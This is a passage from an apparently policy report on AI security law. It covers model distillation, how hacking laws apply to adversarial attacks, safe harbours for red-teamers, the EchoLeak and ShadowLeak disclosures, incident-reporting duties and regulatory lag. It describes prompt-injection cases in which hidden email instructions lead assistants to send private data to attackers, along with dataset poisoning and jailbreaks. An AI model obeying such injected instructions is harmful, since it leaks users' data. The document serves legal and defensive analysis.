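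Anthropic also hides Claude's raw reasoning from customers and returns a coded reference to it. According to the company, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in new sessions. It says both companies also secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training.

The US government has backed the accusations. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies'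 development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

The companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three accused in February had yet responded publicly. Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when the Chinese newspaper Global Times reported it in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). It also did not immediately answer a request for comment in September, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

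China's commerce ministry replied that the US agencies' accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. It said distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry's argument is a fair defence of distillation in general, but it doesn't answer the accusation about stolen cards and false identities.

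Anthropic competes with the accused companies and favours export controls on China, so it has an interest in these claims. It says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this. The agencies' advisory gives some independent support, but some of its dates appear inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models by distilling various US models between late 2024 and mid-2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Later updates to V3 may explain the discrepancy, but the advisory should have been clearer.

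Large-scale copying probably took place. It is harder to judge how much it helped, because nobody has published a comparison of the accused companies' models with and without the copied data.

### Existing law on distillation

Stealing weights by hacking is already a crime in most countries, and the main difficulty is catching the thief. Distillation fits existing law less well and largely falls outside the new security laws too. SB 53 concerns the transfer of weights, but distillation does not transfer them. The EU Code's reference to unauthorised access could arguably cover distillation through fraudulent accounts.

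Breach of contract is the most obvious claim. Anthropic's terms prohibit this use, and it doesn't sell commercial access in China. But the party that accepted the terms may be a proxy service or may not exist, and some companies allegedly bought saved conversations from resellers without opening an account. Even if Anthropic won in an American court, it would struggle to enforce the judgment in China.

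Trade-secret law generally protects information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's answers are hardly secret when any customer can buy them, and US law allows reverse engineering. A developer has a better case over the model's hidden reasoning, because the developer took steps to conceal that text and the copier had to get around them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US computer-crime statute, applies more clearly to someone who uses stolen login credentials than to a customer who merely breaks the terms of service. The Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that a White House memorandum found both this statute and federal trade-secret law insufficient against large-scale distillation.

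Copyright probably helps even less, since US law does not protect model output that has no human author. AI developers have also trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, which makes it awkward for them to claim ownership of the output.

Export controls can restrict the transfer of weights abroad, but it is much less clear that answering a question counts as an export. The US government could instead put a company on its Entity List, and suppliers would then need a licence to send it controlled American technology. Hansen supports this. A listing would avoid having to enforce a court judgment in China, but it would also let the government act without proving its case in public.

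Privacy law may be more useful. If Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded conversations containing customers' names and company data without telling the customers, European regulators could investigate on behalf of the Europeans affected, and they would not have to decide whether distillation is theft.

### Proposed rules on distillation

The main US proposal is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of companies that extract models and provide for sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it without objection, but Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. A narrower bipartisan bill from October would have NIST develop guidance against distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

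何 describes two objections to the House bill. The first is that it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts, so a developer could change which conduct can be sanctioned at any time by editing its website. The second is that the bill requires too little evidence before the government names a company, and might lead the government to rely on what AI companies disclose. Critics suggest limiting the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and publishing a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Both changes would improve the bill without protecting the conduct that Anthropic describes.

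The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that US developers detect suspicious patterns, share information with each other and cloud companies, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. The last recommendation is risky because a researcher or hospital wrongly flagged as a copier would receive worse answers without knowing it. If the developer blocked the account instead, an innocent customer would at least notice and could complain.

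### Open-weight and small developers

Strict security rules could favour large companies with closed models. A start-up with thirty employees can't easily afford the insider-threat programme, constant monitoring and elite outside testers that RAND includes in SL3. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, might also see little reason to guard weights they plan to release.

The laws mostly avoid these problems. California and New York exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue from their security provisions, and California's apply only to unreleased weights. The EU Code's security duties end when a developer publishes a model's weights. The Code also exempts any model less capable than one already available for download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. RAND likewise excluded published models, though it argued that developers should consider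 the risks before publishing.

The revenue threshold leaves a gap, because a model can be worth stealing even if its developer earns little. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a very capable model but sold nothing would fall outside the states' security provisions. The EU has no revenue threshold for Article 55, so this objection does not apply there. One reply is that any company able to train such a model can also afford decent security, since RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4. This reply will weaken as training costs fall over time.

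Distillation can also widen the Code's exemption. If a company distills a leading closed model and publishes the resulting weights, every closed model less capable than the published one becomes exempt from the Code's security commitment. This is logical, because the abilities are already public, but it also means that failing to stop distillation can gradually remove the reason for protecting weights.

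Rules on distillation could burden small developers more than rules on theft, because many of them train on the outputs of larger models. A ban based on terms of service would let the largest companies decide what their smaller competitors may train on. The narrower test, which requires both account fraud and systematic extraction, would not cover a small developer that pays for an account in its own name, though the larger company could still sue it for breach of contract.

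## Who may look for flaws and who must report them

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. Congress passed it in the 1980s with break-ins in mind, but many attacks on AI systems involve no break-in. Instead, the attacker gives the model an input that causes it to make a mistake. Whether this counts as hacking also matters to researchers, who use the same methods to look for flaws.

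### What the hacking laws prohibit

Two CFAA offences matter most here. The first is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, or exceeding authorised access, and so obtaining information. The second is knowingly transmitting a "program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation. Damage means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Victims can also sue, usually if they have lost at least $5,000.

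The Supreme Court narrowed the access offence in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had searched a police database for information to sell. The Court held that he had not exceeded authorised access, because his job allowed him to use the database, though not for that purpose. Under the Court's test, a user either is or is not allowed into a given part of a computer system. Someone who is allowed in but uses that part for a forbidden purpose may breach a contract or lose a job, but does not commit this offence.

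The Budapest Convention, the main international treaty on cybercrime, requires its roughly 80 member countries to criminalise acts including accessing a computer system "without right", altering or damaging data without right, and seriously hindering a system by entering or changing data. Each country writes its own offences and may, for example, limit the offence of illegal access to cases where someone got past a security measure.

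### An altered road sign

Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, imagine the founder of a driverless-car company altering stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars read them as speed limit signs. A car fails to stop and someone is injured. A prosecutor could argue that the founder committed a hacking offence by transmitting "information" to the car through its camera. Courts have interpreted this offence broadly when public safety was at risk, as in *United States v. Mitra*, where the defendant had jammed an emergency radio system.

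The defence would reply that the founder did not bypass any security and that the car's computer was undamaged. The computer processed the image normally but reached the wrong answer. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, similarly thought that neither offence was likely to apply to evasion attacks on a paid image-recognition service, even on the broadest interpretation.

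The defence probably has the better argument. Calo and colleagues point out that if altering a sign were hacking, wearing makeup to confuse an airport's face-recognition camera might be too. Relying on other laws to prosecute the founder would sacrifice little, since tampering with road signs and endangering drivers are already crimes. The Budapest Convention is no easier to apply, because the founder accessed nothing and a sticker becomes computer data only when the car's camera photographs it.

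### A poisoned public dataset

Suppose an attacker poisons a public dataset by buying an expired web domain that the dataset links to and changing the images there, and a developer then trains a model on them. The offence of unauthorised access hardly applies, because the attacker changed only a website they owned.

The damage offence is more promising, since a poisoned model may give wrong answers to everyone who uses it. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought poisoning would probably count as damage. But the attacker in their example sends bad data directly to a system that, like Tay, learns from its users. When a developer downloads a public dataset, it is less clear that the attacker transmitted anything. Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024), in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, suggest that a court could treat the person who downloads the data as the attacker's unwitting tool,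 but they call this a novel theory.

It is also unclear what counts as unauthorised when a developer invites contributions from the public. In another of Calo and colleagues' examples, a lender asks internet users to rate how risky various activities are. Teenagers submit thousands of skateboarding pictures and rate them all as cautious. One of the teenagers, whose social media page is full of skateboarding, gets a loan and defaults. They may have exploited a flaw or just followed the lender's careless rules. In *United States v. Kane*, a court refused to apply the CFAA to a gambler who had found a sequence of buttons that made a poker machine pay out.

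The case would be much easier if the attacker had broken into the dataset's server and swapped the files, which would be ordinary hacking under the CFAA and data interference under the Convention. But the owner of the expired domain altered only their own data, so a prosecutor would have to show that the poisoning seriously hindered the developer's system. This would be difficult with a backdoor that almost never activates.

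### An injected instruction

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is often a customer who is allowed to use the chatbot. Whether getting it to reveal its system prompt is a crime depends on whether the customer reached a closed "area" of the computer. Albert and colleagues find support for two answers in *Van Buren*. If the offence requires entering the closed area, typing in the usual chat box is not a crime. They compare this to a thief who tricks someone into revealing a secret through a closed door. If obtaining information from the closed area is enough, the customer may be guilty.

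In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, Kilovaty (2024) argues that bypassing a model's restrictions is unauthorised access, much like SQL injection. Kilovaty acknowledges the objection that code should count as an access restriction only if it is a "real barrier" rather than a "speed bump". The objection is serious because users have repeatedly found new jailbreaks after developers blocked old ones. The comparison with SQL injection also fits some attacks better than others. Extracting another customer's records resembles taking them from a database, but a jailbroken model that writes a forbidden recipe may be producing text that nobody had stored.

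Indirect injection does more obvious harm but is harder to fit into the access offence. An attacker might email a hidden instruction that makes the recipient's agent forward private messages. Khanna argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that the attacker does not bypass any access barrier, because the agent already had permission to read both the email and the private messages.

A recent ruling could widen this gap. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's website for its users. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). By analogy, if an agent were hijacked, its owner would be accessing the mailbox, which the owner is allowed to do. But a court could also reason that the person accessing it is whoever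 gives the agent the task, which would make the attacker responsible for an injected task. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the question was new and that the court decided it on the facts presented.

The gap is probably narrower in criminal cases than Khanna suggests. A separate federal statute punishes anyone who wilfully causes "an act to be done" that would be a crime if they did it themselves. The statute does not say that whoever carries out the act must be a person, so it seems to cover using a stranger's agent to read the stranger's mail. The Budapest Convention may be even easier to apply, at least in countries that don't require the attacker to get past a security measure, because the attacker plainly had no right to the mail.

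Some prompt injections can be handled without hacking laws. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV obtains no information and does no lasting damage to the software, so the CFAA is a poor fit, but an employer could withdraw a job offer. Courts can also discipline people who try to manipulate them. Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking* describes a Brazilian labour court's sanctions over prompt injection in May 2026. SC Media's *Hacking laws are a round hole for machine learning’s square peg* suggests that companies may do better with contract law, or with trade-secret law if someone reverse-engineers a model.

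### The legal risk to honest researchers

*Van Buren* reduced the risk to researchers. Before it, four federal appeals courts had held that using a computer for an improper purpose, such as one its terms of service forbid, could exceed authorised access, while three had held that it could not. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that, under the broader view, copying a model through queries might be a crime simply because the terms banned reverse engineering. They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower view and argued that this would improve security. They wrote that malicious attackers ignore terms of service, so the broader view is most likely to deter researchers who read them.

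The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act has no exception for research, and good motives are no defence. A researcher who gets past a login to show that it is weak has still intentionally accessed the system. Experiments on live systems could also count as causing damage. For example, feeding poisoned examples to a working spam filter to prove that it can be corrupted may make it worse for every user. Testing a private copy avoids this risk, but the company can then say that the real filter would have resisted the attack.

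In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors to decline cases about good-faith security research, a policy that *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) quotes. Albert and colleagues point out that the department could withdraw the policy at any time. The policy also does not stop companies from suing. In 2024 OpenAI told a court that the *New York Times*, which was suing it over copyright, had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. Still, *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) considers the long-standing legal risks now better understood and in some respects much lower.

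Researchers probably lose accounts more often than they are prosecuted. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Replacing suspended accounts can cost hundreds of dollars. The paper's broader evidence of deterrence comes from informal conversations among researchers already doing this work, so it can't show how many others gave up, and losing their work may be the greater harm.

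### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises. Under the first, a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA and waive any terms of service that forbid it. Under the second, a technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise these researchers' accounts, and would let them appeal any penalty. Researchers would in turn report flaws promptly, avoid other people's data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

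The proposal covers any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, including jailbreaks. Many existing policies protected only conventional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, because it could then promise protection and withdraw it when the findings were embarrassing. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time let the company be the sole judge.

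The most obvious objection is that malicious users could claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer it well for the legal promise. A court would look at what the person did, and anyone who stole data or broke the disclosure rules would have no protection. The technical promise is harder to defend, because a company has to decide whether to block an account before it knows what the user will do. The companies accused of distilling Claude allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and a general rule against suspending self-declared researchers would have helped them.

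Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of the access they grant. Alternatively, independent reviewers could hear appeals after a suspension. Advance approval is safer for the company, but it could exclude independent researchers, such as the artist Midjourney suspended. Offering both would be sensible, with stricter automatic limits for people who have not registered.

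A company's promise to researchers cannot bind prosecutors or waive the rights of customers whose messages a researcher reads. Producing some content, such as sexual images of children, can also be a crime whatever the purpose. Only governments can solve these problems. Portugal partly did so in 2025 by exempting good-faith security research from some cybercrime offences under strict conditions.

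Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft of it, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues found its scope unclear. More than 350 other researchers and experts signed a letter supporting legal protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay people for finding flaws, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that its clients can adopt.

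Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models under the Code's conditions. This is the closest any official document has come to the proposal. But the Code is voluntary, and the promise mainly helps evaluators whom a signatory has agreed to give access.

US copyright law, which bans circumventing technical protections on copyrighted works, has changed less. Researchers asked the Copyright Office to exempt AI red-teaming from this ban. The Office refused in 2024, but doubted that some common techniques violated the ban. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the outcome in part. The next round of decisions is due in 2027.

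### EchoLeak, from discovery to repair

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit it by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved the email while answering a question, it could follow the instructions to collect private information and put it into a request that went to the attacker, without the employee clicking anything.

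| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Aim's researchers report the flaw to Microsoft |
| 9 April 2025 | Microsoft's flaw gets a reserved number, CVE-2025-32711 |
| May 2025 | Microsoft fixes the flaw on its own servers |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft and Aim make it public |

The dates of the report and repair come from Willison (2025) and Information Security Buzz, and the other dates come from the record on GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a flaw. Microsoft issued this one itself, as large software companies usually do for their own products.

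Much of the system worked well. The researchers reported privately, Microsoft repaired the service before anyone published the details, and customers did not have to install anything. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The repair took about four months, longer than the usual 90 days of confidentiality. A researcher who published after 90 days would have exposed customers who could do little to protect themselves except stop using Copilot.

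The CVE record for the Copilot flaw is less useful to customers than one for ordinary software, which normally lists the affected versions so that a company can check its computers and install the right update. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and its record gives no version number. Customers therefore had to trust that Microsoft's repair worked and that later changes to the model would not undo it.

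Even the severity of EchoLeak was unclear. Microsoft scored it 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, or "high". The score depends partly on whether a flaw in one component affects others. Microsoft scored EchoLeak as doing so, and the database did not. Either judgment is defensible for an assistant that reads email, documents and chats together. A company that handles critical flaws first could have treated EchoLeak very differently depending on which score it used.

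### Flaws that recur or have no full fix

EchoLeak's CVE record also covers only one product. Willison, a software developer, wrote that the same kind of attack had already appeared in a dozen other products. In ShadowLeak, which researchers reported in June 2025, hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from a user's Gmail inbox. OpenAI fixed it in early August, about two months after Microsoft published EchoLeak. Each flaw gets its own CVE number, so a company that looked up EchoLeak would not learn from the number that its other assistants might have the same weakness.

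Willison attributes these attacks to a combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Vendors can repair a product by removing one of the three, such as the route out. This makes the product safer, but the model may still follow hidden instructions, and the flaw can return when the vendor adds a feature that opens a new route. A record marked "fixed" can therefore be accurate about the product but wrongly suggest that the model no longer follows hidden instructions.

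No single vendor can fix a jailbreak that works on models from five companies. The researcher has to tell all five, and the slowest may determine when it is safe to publish. If none has a complete fix, a 90-day limit loses much of its purpose. Waiting longer protects users only if attackers don't find the technique themselves, while publishing lets customers restrict what their systems can do. A reasonable compromise would be to describe the general weakness and useful precautions publicly after 90 days, and withhold the working prompt for longer.

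The older vulnerability system can describe a whole class of flaws. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a note in which CERT, a federally funded US security centre, warns that a common way of training classifiers leaves them open to deliberate misclassification. Such a warning comes with no patch, so it works more like safety advice than a recall notice. Companies need records of both the products they can repair and the weaknesses they have to design around.

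### Who must report an incident

Coordinated disclosure is mostly voluntary. Reporting laws make some companies tell the authorities after something has gone wrong, but they define "wrong" very differently.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority |
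| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules from 11 September 2026 | An attacker exploits a vulnerability in a product, or a severe incident affects the product's security | Early warning in 24 hours and details in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available, or a month after the details for an incident | National cyber incident team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |
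| California SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same as California's | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
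| UK plan of October 2026 | "Serious incidents and near misses", not yet defined | Not announced | Not announced |

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it will have little effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027. Under California's definition, a developer would not have to report the theft of a leading model's weights in itself if nobody was hurt, even though its published safety framework must cover preventing such theft.

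On 12 October 2026, the UK government announced a plan to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI-powered threats and loss of control (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). As introduced in 2025, the bill would require the organisations it covers to report significant cyber incidents within 24 hours and give details within 72. The amendments may follow that pattern, but the government has not said so.

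The plan's mention of near misses could be valuable. Microsoft found no sign that attackers had used EchoLeak, so a flaw like it would not trigger the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities, though the Act lets companies report near misses voluntarily. A well-drafted duty to report them could bring such cases to a regulator before an attacker finds the same weakness in another product.

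### An agent that leaks customer mail

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails. An attacker sends the agent a message with a hidden instruction, and the agent forwards 5,000 customers' correspondence to an outside address, but nobody is physically hurt.

Article 73 probably doesn't apply, because answering a retailer's email is not a listed high-risk use. If the same attack hit a high-risk system, such as hiring software that leaked applicants' letters, the provider might have to report it. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, and the leak could breach the rules that protect it. The provider would then have up to 15 days to report the leak.

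The Cyber Resilience Act fits this case better. An attacker has exploited a weakness in the agent to obtain confidential data, so the agent's manufacturer would probably have to send a warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack. The retailer would not have this duty, because it only uses the product. The Act covers products and the remote processing they depend on, but generally not stand-alone online services. It would cover an agent inside an email program that the retailer installs, but might not cover the same agent on a website. Other EU cybersecurity rules may apply to the operator in that case.

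It's also unclear what the manufacturer should report after a second attack. If the vulnerability is language models' general weakness to prompt injection, one report might cover years of attacks. If each new wording counts as a separate vulnerability, the manufacturer of a popular agent could be sending warnings every day. Reporting each distinct route by which data got out would be more useful, because the manufacturer can close that route and other companies can check their own products for it.

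California's law would not require a report, since there was no death, injury or catastrophic risk. New York's probably would not either. The UK plan might cover the leak as a "serious incident", but much of the plan concerns loss of control. US agencies would not classify a hijacked agent as a control incident, because an attacker instructed it. If the UK adopts a similar distinction, it should make sure the bill's ordinary cyber rules cover hijacked agents.

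The clearest duty to report comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a law that is not about AI. The retailer must normally tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning that personal data has leaked, and must also tell customers if the risk to them is high. The authority would learn whose mail leaked and roughly how, but the duty does not ensure that other retailers using the same agent are warned.

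All these deadlines depend on somebody noticing the leak. With ShadowLeak, data could leave from OpenAI's servers without appearing in the user's browser or in the monitoring on a company's own computers. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that mandatory reporting must come with oversight of what agents do while they run, because companies have disclosed some incidents months late. The retailer would then need to log every message the agent read and every address it contacted.

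## Why rules fall behind attacks, and which designs adapt

Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022. The EU's requirement that high-risk AI systems withstand attacks first applies on 2 December 2027, almost five years and three months later.

### From a blog post to a legal duty

*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) described how Riley Goodside hid an order in text that an OpenAI language model was supposed to translate, and the model obeyed it. Goodside then suggested a way of quoting the text as a defence, but another user, Brian Mastenbrook, bypassed it. On 15 September, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot built on the same model, and users made it reveal its instructions and threaten to overthrow the president over remote work. The next day, Willison admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had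 no reliable defence.

Attackers needed three days to reach a live product. The European duty will have taken 1,907.

| Stage | From | To | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | 12 September 2022, the attack gets its name | 1 August 2024, the AI Act enters into force | 689 | 36% |
| Standard-writing and preparation | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2026, the original start date | 731 | 38% |
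| Postponement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027, the new start date | 487 | 26% |

The last two stages are in practice a single period of preparation. The European Union postponed the duty because the standards and the national authorities were late, so it will have spent 1,218 days, nearly two thirds of the total, preparing to apply a law it had already passed. It allowed some of that time deliberately, because companies need time to redesign products. Other laws, such as data protection law, covered some prompt injections in the meantime.

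Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes to the Act more cosmetic than real and argues that they only gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but someone who wanted stricter rules could also call the changes cosmetic, because the amendment did not change the wording of Article 15.

### Threat lists and slow agreement

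The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before prompt injection had a name. The Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models, including large language models, according to the European Parliament's research service. But they did not add prompt injection, the best-known weakness of large language models, to Article 15(5)'s list of threats, even though the Act was published 22 months after Willison first posted about the attack.

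Only the legislature can change that list. The 2026 amendment gave the Commission power to alter several details of the Act and of the machinery rules, but not the list. Although legislators treated the amendment as urgent, it took almost eight months from proposal to signature.

A court could still apply the general duty to prompt injection. A bigger problem is that the people who implement the law work from the list, as the drafters of the cybersecurity standard did.

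American drafters use lists too. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text of a bill before the US House, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model does something on a list, which starts with helping to develop weapons. Trahan has since revised the bill.

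Technical standards are easier to change than statutes, but their authority comes from agreement among experts and national bodies, so attacks that experts still argue about tend to be left for a later edition. The 2026 amendment also tells the Commission to request further standards, based on the AI standards already cited in the Official Journal, for products that also fall under sector law. A lift manufacturer may therefore have to wait for the general cybersecurity standard and then for a second one that builds on it.

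### Models that change after approval

A certificate or conformity assessment describes a system as it was when examined, but the developer may later replace the model, edit the system prompt or connect a new tool. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the July bill required a new report on risks and capabilities when a developer deployed a "substantially modified" model. Giving an unchanged model access to email might not count as a substantial modification, even though an attacker could then use an injected instruction to send data out.

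A certificate can also become outdated when attackers learn something new. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies log prompt injections, monitor how often attacks succeed and manage patches for as long as a system is in use. It also blames weak defences and inconsistent rules on a habit of treating governance as an afterthought. That explanation does not fit the EU well, because the EU legislated early but took years to apply its legislation.

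The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. The Commission was going to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan, but the 2026 amendment replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This lets each provider fit the plan to its own organisation, but it will also make it harder for an authority to compare how often attacks succeed against different products.

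The exemption for systems already on the market could discourage providers from making them more secure. If replacing a model with one that resists attacks better counts as a significant design change, the provider loses the exemption and has to meet every high-risk requirement, so keeping the weaker model would be cheaper. Legislators could fix this by letting providers improve security without losing the exemption.

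### What regulators do not know

A regulator cannot update a rule to cover an attack it has not heard of, and developers usually learn about new attacks first. They have the logs of what users and attackers typed, and they employ many of the people who can interpret those logs.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) illustrates the difference in resources with figures from 2017. The US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion that year, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. The comparison is loose because the foundation is not a regulator and Alphabet did not spend all of that money on AI. Still, probably no security regulator could match a large developer's budget for studying its own models.

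The 2026 amendment's recitals urge the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. A recital does not provide a budget, and the AI Office will have to compete for these people with the companies it supervises.

### How companies avoid a rule

Companies can also make a rule less effective by changing their products or structure. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. A company may try to escape the law's scope, fit into an exemption, or move into a category with lighter duties.

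Chrysler did the last of these with a small car in 2001. It chose a distance between the wheels that made the car a "light truck" under US environmental rules, which were less strict for trucks. But imported trucks were taxed, so Chrysler imported the cars as passenger cars and then removed the rear seats to make them trucks again.

AI companies have a reason to try something similar. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17 per cent to development costs. They describe a tactic called the "human veneer", in which a company adds a person who is free to ignore the model's advice, then argues that the product lacks the autonomy that the Act's definition of an AI system requires. People tend to rely too heavily on such advice, so adding a person may not protect anyone.

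This looks weak as a legal argument. The Act's definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy" and lists recommendations among the outputs, so software that ranks CVs for a recruiter should still qualify. Yew and colleagues also had little evidence of companies avoiding the Act and relied mostly on precedents from other fields.

The 2026 amendment may have given providers a better opportunity to avoid the rules. Whether a component has a safety function now depends on its intended purpose, which the provider determines, and the recitals exclude functions that serve only convenience or efficiency. A lift manufacturer might describe the software that closes the doors as a convenience. The definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people, so that description should fail if the doors could crush someone, but an authority would have to notice it and challenge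 it.

Numerical thresholds are easy to follow, but companies can also easily plan to stay below them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July FRONTIER Act on the forum LessWrong, explains that the bill covered developers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months counted as "large" and had further duties, including an annual independent audit. A company approaching the $1 billion threshold could have a partner pay for part of the work. Legislators can close such a gap once they see it, but each amendment takes time and companies can then look for another gap.

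### General duties without a threat list

Some regulatory designs, such as a general duty on manufacturers to make their products secure, cope with new attacks better than others. Suppose somebody discovers a new way to hijack home assistants and uses it to turn on people's ovens. Under a general duty, manufacturers must respond as soon as a reasonable company would know about the attack, and nobody needs to amend the rules first.

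General duties are attracting interest in Washington. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

The EU's AI Act already has an adaptive rule for one kind of attack. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned the sale of systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the recitals, safeguards should match the state of the art and account for foreseeable ways of getting around them, and the provider should correct the safeguards when someone reports a new way around them. In effect, providers must keep fixing jailbreaks that produce this material,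 without legislators having to list them.

This duty is workable partly because an inspector can recognise the forbidden output. With home assistants, the inspector has to decide how many hijackings a reasonable manufacturer would have prevented. Until a court settles this, some companies will spend far more than they need to, and others will do very little and say the attack was unforeseeable. The judgment may come years after attackers have moved on. In the meantime, authorities in the 27 EU countries could reach different conclusions about the same product.

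### Specifications an agency can update

The legislature could instead set the general duty and let an agency maintain the list of attacks and tests in an annex. After the oven attack, the agency would add a test for it, perhaps within a few months, and manufacturers would then know what they had to do.

The EU uses this design only in some places, such as the Commission's fallback common specifications. The Commission will also put the AI requirements for machinery into an annex that it can amend, though the annex must reflect what the AI Act already requires. Otherwise, the 2026 amendment mostly moved away from this design. It removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt binding rules under the Act, including its power over the monitoring template, on the grounds that they were not strictly necessary.

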